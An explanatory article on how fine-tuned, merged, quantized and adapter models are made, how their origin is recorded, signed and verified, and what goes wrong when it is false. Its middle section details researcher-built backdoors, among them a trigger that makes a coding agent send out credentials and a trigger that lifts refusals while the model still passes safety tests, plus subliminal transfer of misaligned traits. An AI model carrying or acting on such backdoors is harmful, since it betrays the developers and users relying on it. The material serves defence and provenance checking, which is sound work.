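# Tracking, Signing and Recalling Fine-Tuned, Adapted and Merged AI Models

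## How model variants are made, and what a record of origin can show

A model variant is an AI model made by altering an existing one. A developer trains a base model at great cost and publishes its files. Other people then specialise it, shrink it or merge it with related models, and still others alter the results, forming family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public website (a "hub") where people share models, and found that these family trees vary widely in size and shape.

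A record of origin, or provenance, is evidence of who made a variant, from which parent models and by what method. Such records range from a line of text the uploader typed to a cryptographic signature, and they differ a good deal in what they prove. Readers can judge them better if they know how a variant's files differ from those of its parents.

### Weights and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables, or matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up about 14 gigabytes.

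A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some moment in its training, but people use the word for two different things. A full training checkpoint includes the optimizer states, which are running statistics that the training algorithm keeps about the weights. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on storing checkpoints efficiently, calls these files essential for resuming training. Published checkpoints usually leave out the optimizer states. They contain the weights, a configuration file that gives the shape of the network, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. These are enough to run and alter the model, but not to find out how its maker trained it.

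### Fine-tunes

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Two organizations with no contact between them might fine-tune the same base model, A, with one producing model B and the other model C.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the old weights plus a change with just as many entries, so each fine-tune of GPT-3 means storing another 175 billion numbers. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuned language models with their bases and found that the weights had usually shifted by no more than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training could quickly push the shift to around 0.03. The fine-tuned model is therefore numerically very close to its base, but it runs without the base, and someone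 can download and use it without learning that the base exists.

### Merges

Now somebody who has trained nothing takes B and C and combines their weights arithmetically into a new model, M. Several of the common methods build on one by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base's weights from those of a fine-tune, which leaves only the change that the fine-tuning made, and then add one or more such changes back to the base. With a separate coefficient for each parent, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), the formula is

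M = A + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − A)

where θᵢ stands for the weights of the i-th fine-tune and λᵢ for the share of its change that goes in.

For example, suppose B has a coefficient of 0.6 and C has one of 0.4, and a particular weight is 0.5000 in A, 0.5010 in B and 0.4995 in C. The weight changes by +0.0010 in B and −0.0005 in C, so the merged weight is 0.5000 + 0.6 × 0.0010 − 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.5004. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the base cancels out and M is 0.6B + 0.4C. The person who makes M therefore doesn't need a copy of A, and may honestly list B and C as the parents without knowing that both descend from A.

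Coefficients can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. A list of that model's parents would include one trained on toxic text, so a reader who saw only the list would probably assume the model was more toxic than the original.

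Three refinements turn up often in the records of merged models:

- SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line.
- TIES, by Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, discards the smallest changes, picks for each weight the direction with the greater total movement, and averages only the changes that go that way. If both changes in the example survive the first step, the plus sign wins and C's change drops out.
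- DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, sets a random share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, B's change of +0.0010 becomes either 0 or +0.0100.

Averaging two networks usually gives a usable model only because the parents share a base. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so two networks trained from scratch may keep the same skill in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tunes of one base keep the base's arrangement. They also lie close together, which matters because of a bound on the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the loss of an even average exceeds the mean loss of its two parents by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between them. This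 bound applies to overall error and doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour.

Merging also takes very little computing power. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that reads a short text file naming the parents, the method and its settings, and that can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. (It can also stack layers from different models into a taller one, in which case the formula above does not apply.) The paper reports a test on a real counterpart of A, B and C, merging Meditron-7B, a medical model based on Llama 2 7B, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The model merged with SLERP scored 36.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the one merged with a combination of DARE and TIES scored 27.6%. A record that names the parents but not the method therefore omits much of what determines the child's quality.

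### Quantized copies

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. If M is a 14-gigabyte file with 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy Q takes up about 3.5 gigabytes plus a little overhead. Q runs on cheaper hardware but is somewhat less accurate.

Suppose the 16 available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The weight of 0.5004 in M then becomes 0.5, and so would the matching weight in A, B or C. Some other weights differ just enough between the models to round to neighbouring values, so 4-bit copies of the four models would still differ. But nobody can recover M from Q, because rounding discards the exact weights.

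M alone does not determine Q either. *any4* (Elhoushi and Johnson, 2025) compares several 4-bit formats that represent numbers differently, and notes that most quantization methods calibrate on hundreds of samples from a dataset. Two people who quantize M with different formats or different samples will generally get different files.

### Adapters

The last member of the family, L, is an adapter that someone trains on M. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that does nothing without the model underneath. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced. It leaves each chosen weight matrix W₀ of the underlying model frozen and learns a correction to it:

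W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the trainer picks in advance, and the constant α sets how strongly the correction acts. A and B here are matrices, unrelated to the models A and B. Training starts with every entry of B set to zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) counts an adapter's entries as its rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. A rank-16 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix therefore has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 entries, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. People often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which saves more. Hu and colleagues cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes in this way, though running the result still requires the original 350 gigabytes.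 Adapters have become very common for models that generate text or images. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that only around half the variants of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, use them, while variants of newer models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly do.

Two properties of adapters complicate any record of origin. First, the product BA has the same shape as W₀, so a modifier can add the two and publish the sum as a full-size model that looks like an ordinary fine-tune. Second, the thin matrices fit any weight matrix of the right size, so an adapter L made for model M can be added just as easily to model A, B or C, with different behaviour each time.

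If A has 7 billion weights in 32 layers, and L is a rank-16 adapter for two 4096 by 4096 matrices in each layer, the family looks like this:

| Model | What it is | Approximate size | Files needed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base model | 14 GB | A |
| B, C | Full fine-tunes of A by two organizations | 14 GB each | B or C alone |
| M | Merge, 0.6B + 0.4C | 14 GB | M |
| Q | 4-bit copy of M | 3.5 GB | Q |
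| L | Adapter trained on M | 17 MB | L and M |

### Who can see what

The base developer knows how A was made, including the training data and the code. Once the weights are public, the developer can see what others do with them only if those others publish their work too.

Anyone who makes B, C, M, Q or L is a modifier. A modifier knows its own step and has the parents' files, but for anything earlier it depends on what the parents' makers chose to record. The maker of M can merge its parents without seeing any of either parent's training data, which *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists among the advantages of merging.

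The hub stores the uploaded files and records which account each came from, but it did not monitor the training. On Hugging Face, the model card, a page describing the model, has a field called base_model for the parent model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader can specify this field, and the site then infers whether the relation is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, unless the uploader sets that too. Recording the link from Q back to M is voluntary, though Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people who upload quantized versions to fill in the field.

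A deployer, the organization that runs a model as a service, has the model's files and can test them freely, but it sees the model's ancestry only as the hub or the modifier presents it. The user gets answers and a product name, and usually cannot tell whether the answers come from M, from Q or from M with L attached.

### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same digest, changing one bit of one weight yields a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. So someone who has the right digest from a trusted source can download the model from an untrusted one and check that it matches. This fails if the digest came from the same page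 as the file, because anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the digest too. Digests also don't show whether two files are similar, so those of M and Q look as unrelated as the digests of any two files picked at random.

A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The publisher has two linked keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it gives out. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature for the digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the digest. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check without the private key. Because a model consists of several files, the signer can list them all with their digests in a manifest and sign the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works this way. According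 to the paper, a successful check shows that the model came from the expected source and that nobody has tampered with it since it was signed. That holds as long as the public key really is the publisher's and no one has stolen the private key. Even then, the maker of M can validly sign it while being wrong about where B came from.

### Five claims that people confuse

When someone calls a model "verified", they may mean any of these:

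1. **The file has not changed.** A matching digest supports this, relative to whatever file somebody hashed in the first place.
2. **This publisher released it.** A valid signature supports this, given a trustworthy link between the key and the publisher.
3. **These models are its parents.** Neither a digest nor a signature on the file is evidence of it. It takes a statement from the maker, or a comparison of the weights themselves.
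4. **This procedure produced it.** Here the evidence is the recipe, meaning the data, code and settings along with the parents, and it is much stronger if an outsider can repeat the recipe and get the same result.
5. **It is safe to use.** Only an assessment of the model for a particular use bears on this directly, and tests cover only what the testers thought to try.

The first four can all be true of M while the fifth is false. Suppose that M's digest matches, its maker's signature checks out, B and C really are its parents, and an outsider has repeated the merge with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 and obtained the same file. Suppose also that B and C reliably refused dangerous requests when their makers tested them. M may still comply with such requests. Hammoud and co-authors, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that merging two safety-aligned models (models trained to behave safely) could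 compromise safety. Merging changes the weights that produced the refusals in B and C, so the only way to learn how M behaves is to test it.

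## What goes wrong when a model's origin is unknown or false

In the example of M, everybody told the truth about where the model came from, and it still needed testing. On public hubs, records of a model's origin are often missing or unverified. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a paper on a tool that infers a model's parents from its weights. The paper cites an earlier survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Hugging Face does not verify the parents that uploaders list for the rest.

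Without a reliable record of a model's origin, someone can take over a trusted publisher's name, hide a harmful behaviour in an altered copy, misstate a model's parents, or pass on a trait without noticing. Misstated parentage has been found in real releases, including a major commercial product, but most of what is known about the other problems comes from researchers who staged them to show that they were possible.

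### Taking over a publisher's name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher and title, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1, and a program can download the model with that string alone. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the same string doesn't always lead to the same publisher. After a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old title, and every program that still used the string would download the new files.

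Users might get some warning, because downloads fail between the deletion and the takeover. But they get none if the original publisher first transferred its models to another account, for instance after an acquisition. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. The redirect continues even after the publisher deletes the old account, but if an attacker then registers the old account name, requests go to the attacker's files instead.

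Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models directly from Hugging Face and marks some of them as verified. The researchers found verified models whose publishers no longer existed, registered one of the names, and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed it, they got into the container running the model, which had limited access within Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the same permissions as the customer's endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

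Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Unit 42 considers the problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone. It recommends requesting a specific commit (a saved version of the repository with its own identifier) or keeping a private copy. Unit 42 carried out the takeovers it describes and removed the malicious code afterwards, so the study documents exposure but no actual victims.

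In an earlier demonstration, PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. In 2023 the company uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A careful reader could have spotted the misspelling, but not a reused name, which is identical to the real one.

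Attackers have distributed malicious model files, though the known method is cruder than editing weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* cites a warning from security researchers at F5 Labs about Pickle, a file format that can run code when a file is loaded. Attackers have used Pickle files to hide executable programs. A scanner can look for such code, although F5 Labs cautions against treating a hub's scans as a guarantee. Scanning for code also can't detect harmful behaviour stored in the weights, because that behaviour isn't written as code.

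### Backdoors in altered models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a date. In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built one to see how much effort it took, and published the results as ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. (An abliterated model is one that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The company put the word in its title because it considers these models the most popular reason for downloading altered weights unchecked.)

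ProjectDiscovery trained a small adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and merged it into the model's weights. It then connected the model to Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that lets a model read files and run commands on a developer's computer. The model issued the attacker's command in all 50 tests that contained the trigger and made the correct tool call in all 50 that did not. In the full demonstration, it sent a project's credentials to the researchers as soon as the trigger appeared. The work cost less than $50. On a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, tampering with 1% of the training examples made the backdoor fire 75% to 98% of the time, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99% or above.

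Fifty correct answers out of fifty are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, so the test doesn't prove the model was as good as the original. But a buyer who ran the same test without the trigger would have had no reason to suspect the model.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, a study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, hid a backdoor in a part of the model that an incomplete check might skip. Some recent models have a built-in memory, which consists of a large table of learned values and a much smaller set of weights that control how the model uses them. The researchers changed only the smaller set in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, or 0.019% of the model's 176 billion parameters. Their aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests when it saw a meaningless trigger string. They altered one copy of the model for each of two standard collections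 of harmful requests, and measured how often each version complied:

| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request, and the original complied with two. On a safety test, the altered model would have looked no worse than the original. The copy altered for AdvBench answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

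Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the model's files against a manifest signed by the publisher. It accepted the original and rejected the altered version. Checking only the memory table would have missed the attack, because the table had not changed. The researchers acknowledge that the program cannot catch a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. It would protect someone who wants Alibaba's own release and receives a doctored copy, but not someone who knowingly downloads a stranger's fine-tune, since the stranger can put a valid signature on a backdoored model.

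For such a fine-tune, one option is to compare its weights with those of its base. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor without retraining by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base, because legitimate fine-tuning makes changes across many weights, while this type of implant makes large changes in a few places. The comparison fails if the declared base is not the real one. It may also miss a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, which came from ordinary training and probably changes the weights as broadly as any other fine-tune.

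Microsoft has also built a scanner that looks for the triggers themselves. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, and the scanner uses this to return a ranked list of suspected triggers. It needs the model's files and works best when a trigger always produces the same output. Microsoft doesn't claim it detects every kind of backdoor.

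The researchers built all of these backdoors themselves, and Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because nobody notices a backdoor that works well. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's summary of their joint guidance.

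### Undisclosed and disputed parents

Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his machine and finding the model's identifier in a request.

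Cursor then confirmed the link that the identifier had suggested. Its vice president of developer education, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and describes further pre-training on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, which is compatible with Robinson's figure. Even if Cursor did most of the training, Composer 2 still descends from Kimi K2.5 and may share its flaws, and a customer can't tell from the share of computing power which of the parent's behaviours survived.

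It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, an unsigned article and therefore a weak source, says that the Kimi licence requires products earning more than $20 million a month to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. It puts Cursor's revenue at roughly $167 million a month, and says that Moonshot employees at first alleged a violation and then deleted their posts. In an official statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI. The statement doesn't mention attribution, so it doesn't show whether the partnership waived that requirement.

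The 2024 case of Llama3-V involved copying a finished model. Three student developers released Llama3-V, which handles images as well as text, and claimed to have trained it for under $500. Other users noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The students first replied that they had reused only MiniCPM's tokenizer. MiniCPM's developers then tested Llama3-V on an unusual skill they had taught their own model, reading ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips. They had scanned and labelled the training images themselves and never published them. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model, saying that the third had written the code.

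Reflection-70B, released in September 2024, raised doubts about both its parent and its performance. Matt Shumer, head of HyperWrite, presented it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that outperformed the leading open models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis could not reproduce the claimed scores, and users who compared the published weights with Meta's concluded that the model came from the older Llama 3. Shumer said that something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version performed better, but its odd answers led users to suspect that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer later apologised for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had trained the model, denied serving any other company's model and blamed a bug in the evaluation code for some of the inflated scores. Outsiders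 could settle which model the published weights came from because they had the files, but they could not inspect the hosted version, so the only evidence about it is its answers and Chaudhary's denial.

Bin Adil and Aamir note that such investigations have depended on somebody with the right skills having free time. Even a careful comparison may not settle the dispute, as when Huawei denied in 2025 that its Pangu model derived from one of Alibaba's. The documented harm in these cases is to credit, licence terms and customers' knowledge of what they are buying. Not knowing a model's origin also creates a practical problem. If somebody had found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5 on the day Composer 2 came out, Cursor's customers would not have known that it might affect them.

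### Traits that pass through training data

A correct record of a model's parentage can still omit an important influence. Suppose models B and C are fine-tuned from the same base model, and C is trained partly on text generated by B. No weights pass from B to C, so a family tree of the weights shows them only as siblings. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model trained this way can acquire a specific trait of the model that generated the text, even when the text appears unrelated to that trait. This differs from the weakened safety behaviour that fine-tuning can cause, and from the harm that can result from combining harmless adapters.

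In the best-known experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in a simple format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. The student named the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told to love owls did not produce this rise.

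The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which was already known to make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This teacher produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

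The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different bases. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, for example, did not pass the preference on to Qwen2.5-7B. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Call the shared starting weights θ₀, and suppose that the teacher has moved from them by a small amount Δ_T. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

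Δ_S ≈ η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η ‖JΔ_T‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, regardless of what the training inputs are about. With a different starting point, the student has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

This argument covers one small step in which the student imitates the teacher's full outputs. The experiments used filtered samples of text and ten passes through the data, so the argument helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that their training tasks were artificial and that they don't know which traits will be passed on this way.

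Later work has reproduced the effect and narrowed the conditions for it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced it largely to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens (pieces of text). Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect. Rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers usually did too, which suggests that ordinary, varied training data may often suppress it. However, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) found that examples selected from existing datasets could pass on hidden preferences even across different model architectures. A shared base model may therefore not be necessary when someone chooses the data for that purpose.

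All of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, not from faults in deployed products. A real case would also be hard to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir treat training on another model's outputs as undetectable by any analysis of weights. Analyzing C's weights could show that it descends from A, but not that B supplied some of its training data.

### Evidence that would have exposed each failure

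The table compares five kinds of evidence: signatures, attestations, fingerprints, behavioural tests and rebuilds from the stated recipe. An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made or tested a model. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that indicates what the model was derived from.

| Failure | Signature | Attestation | Rebuild | Fingerprint | Behavioural test |
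|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused publisher name | Yes, if the user already has the original publisher's key | Yes, if the user requires one signed with that key | Yes, if the original recipe is public | Only if the substitute has a different ancestor | Unreliable; PoisonGPT scored almost the same as the original |
| Backdoored derivative | Yes for a doctored copy of a signed release; no if the attacker is the signer | Not if the maker lies; it does show who made the claim | Yes, if the maker left the tampering out of the stated recipe | Shows the base, not the backdoor; a full comparison of weights may find concentrated edits | Unlikely without the trigger; a scanner may find some triggers |
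| False or missing parentage | No | Yes if honest; a false one is evidence against its signer | Yes, because the claimed parent would give different weights | Yes for Llama3-V and Reflection-70B's public files; Composer 2's weights are not public | Sometimes, as with the bamboo slips |
| Trait inherited through data | No | Names the teacher if the maker recorded it, but not the trait | No; an exact rebuild has the same trait | Shows the shared base, not the teacher | Yes, if someone tests for that trait |

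## Identifying and signing a model's files

A digital signature protects users from a reused publisher name or a doctored copy only if they know whose signature to expect and check it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has offered publishers a common format for signing models, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), since June 2025. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains model-signing, a program that follows OMS.

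### Signing and checking a model

Suppose M's maker wants to sign the folder that contains the model's files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains what the program does with such a folder:

1. It computes a digest of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest, which it writes as an in-toto statement, a standard format for statements about software.
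3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an "envelope", so that they can't get separated.
4. It adds whatever a user will need to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves everything as one file in a format called a Sigstore bundle.

The bundle is a detached signature, stored alongside the model's files without changing them, so OMS works with any file format.

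To check M, a user runs the same program on the downloaded folder. It first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. When Red Hat tried this on one of IBM's Granite models, the check succeeded on the original folder and failed with a "signature mismatch" after Red Hat deleted the configuration file. Added files also cause a failure, although a later version of the program has an option to ignore them. That option is risky if the software that loads the model might also load the added files, because the signature doesn't cover them.

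Signing the manifest prevents an attacker from combining the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. If the maker signed each file separately, every signature in that combination would still be valid. The program can also reduce the manifest to a single root digest, which other documents can use to refer to the whole model.

A signature protects files only from the moment of signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry project, recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers should check the signature of any model they use to build another,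 so the maker of M should check those of B and C before merging them.

### Choosing a key

OMS works with several kinds of keys. They differ mainly in how the user finds out that a key belongs to the publisher.

| Option | What the user must know beforehand | What links the key to the publisher | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | Whatever channel the key came through | The private key |
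| Organizational certificate | A certificate the user trusts | The authority that issued the certificate | The private key |
| Keyless Sigstore | The publisher's login identity and login provider | The login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority | Access to the login |

A bare key is the simplest option and suits two teams that can exchange keys directly. It works badly for a public release, because thousands of strangers need a reliable way to get the key. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name, so a user who trusts the issuer doesn't have to obtain each publisher's key separately. Organizations can also sign their own certificates, but users can trust these only as much as they trust the channel that delivered them.

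NVIDIA uses a certificate for the models in NGC, its model catalog. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the certificate from an NGC web address before checking a model. A user who downloads it again each time depends on the same service for both the model and the certificate, so someone who controlled that service could replace both. Using a saved copy from an earlier download, or comparing the certificate with one from another source, would make the check stronger.

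Publishers who sign with long-lived keys also have to store them safely for years. The program supports hardware devices that hold the private key and sign on the device, which makes the key hard to copy. An intruder who controls the connected computer may still be able to request signatures.

### Keyless signing

Despite its name, keyless signing uses a temporary key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer first proves their identity with a login token. A person can get one by logging in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and an automated training job can use its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties the temporary key to the signer's identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.

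Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public record that it can add entries to but can't remove them from unnoticed. The signer receives proof that the log contains the entry and stores this proof in the bundle. The entry also includes the time of signing, so a user can check that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, even years after it expired.

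The proof is short because the log arranges its digests in a tree. Suppose it has four entries with digests h₁ to h₄. Hashing them in pairs gives

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The root of the tree is H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and the log's operator signs it. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄ and h₁₂. The user computes h₃ from the entry, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20.

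Suppose an employee of M's publisher signs a tampered copy with the company's login identity. Users will reject the copy unless it comes with a proof of inclusion, so the employee can't keep the signing out of the log. But the log accepts any entry with a valid certificate, and its operator doesn't know which releases the company approved. Somebody at the company has to search the log for the company's identity and compare the entries with its planned releases. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells signers to do this and mentions a monitoring tool that was still in development. If nobody watches the log, the tampered copy passes every check a user can run. Monitoring gives a warning only after the signing, when some users may already have downloaded the model.

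Users also have to know which identity to expect. Anyone with a Google account can produce a valid Sigstore signature for any model, so the program asks the user to enter the expected identity and login provider. IBM's *Signature verification* gives both for its Granite models. A user who instead copies the identity from an unfamiliar bundle won't learn from the check whether the signer is the model's real publisher.

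### When the digest changes but the model does not

Digests of files are sometimes too strict. Suppose a company downloads M and saves it again with different software. The new software might write the weights in a different order, add a line to the file's header, or split the weights into eight files instead of three (re-sharding). The signature no longer matches, though every weight is the same and the model behaves as before.

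One solution is to hash the model's tensors, the named tables of numbers that make up its weights, instead of the files that hold them. The hashing program sorts the tensors by name and computes for each one

tᵢ = H(nameᵢ ‖ shapeᵢ ‖ formatᵢ ‖ valuesᵢ)

It then hashes the results together in that order:

D = H(t₁ ‖ t₂ ‖ … ‖ tₙ)

The digest D does not depend on the number of files or how the software arranged them. Because D covers each tensor's name and shape, nobody can rename or reshape a tensor without changing D.

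Changes in numerical precision are harder to handle. Converting M from 16 to 32 bits per weight preserves every value but changes the bytes, so D changes too unless the hashing program first converts all the weights to an agreed format. Converting from 16 bits to 4 changes the values themselves, so Q needs its own digest.

| Change to M | File digests | Tensor digest | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
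| Re-saving or re-sharding | Change | Same | Same |
| Converting from 16 to 32 bits | Change | Changes, unless the program converts the weights first | Same or nearly so |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | Change | Changes | Usually similar |
| Replacing the tokenizer | Tokenizer's digest changes | Same | Possibly very different |

The tensor digest doesn't detect changes to the tokenizer or configuration, so it can supplement the file manifest but not replace it. The model-signing program doesn't offer a tensor digest yet. Its documentation mentions tensors as possible manifest entries, but version 1.1.1 supports only files and parts of files.

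### Identifying an adapter

The maker of adapter L can sign it in the usual way, so a user can confirm that nobody has altered it. But the signature is still valid if the user loads L onto A, B or C instead of M, which produces a model that nobody has tested.

L's configuration file might name M, but that name could later point to different files, as happened when Unit 42 took over abandoned accounts. The signed information about L therefore has to include M's digest. A tensor digest would suit this purpose well because it would still match a copy of M that somebody had only re-sharded.

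L's maker can write M's digest in a small text file in L's folder before signing, so that the manifest covers it, or publish a separate signed statement that L requires M. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the model-signing project, argues for keeping additional facts in separate statements, because people add test results and other records long after a release, and these shouldn't invalidate the original signature. However, the program's documentation still mentions a plan to store more information about the model in the OMS signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance leaves this choice open. It treats signatures that link a model to its dependencies as the second of three levels of maturity, after basic signing of files.

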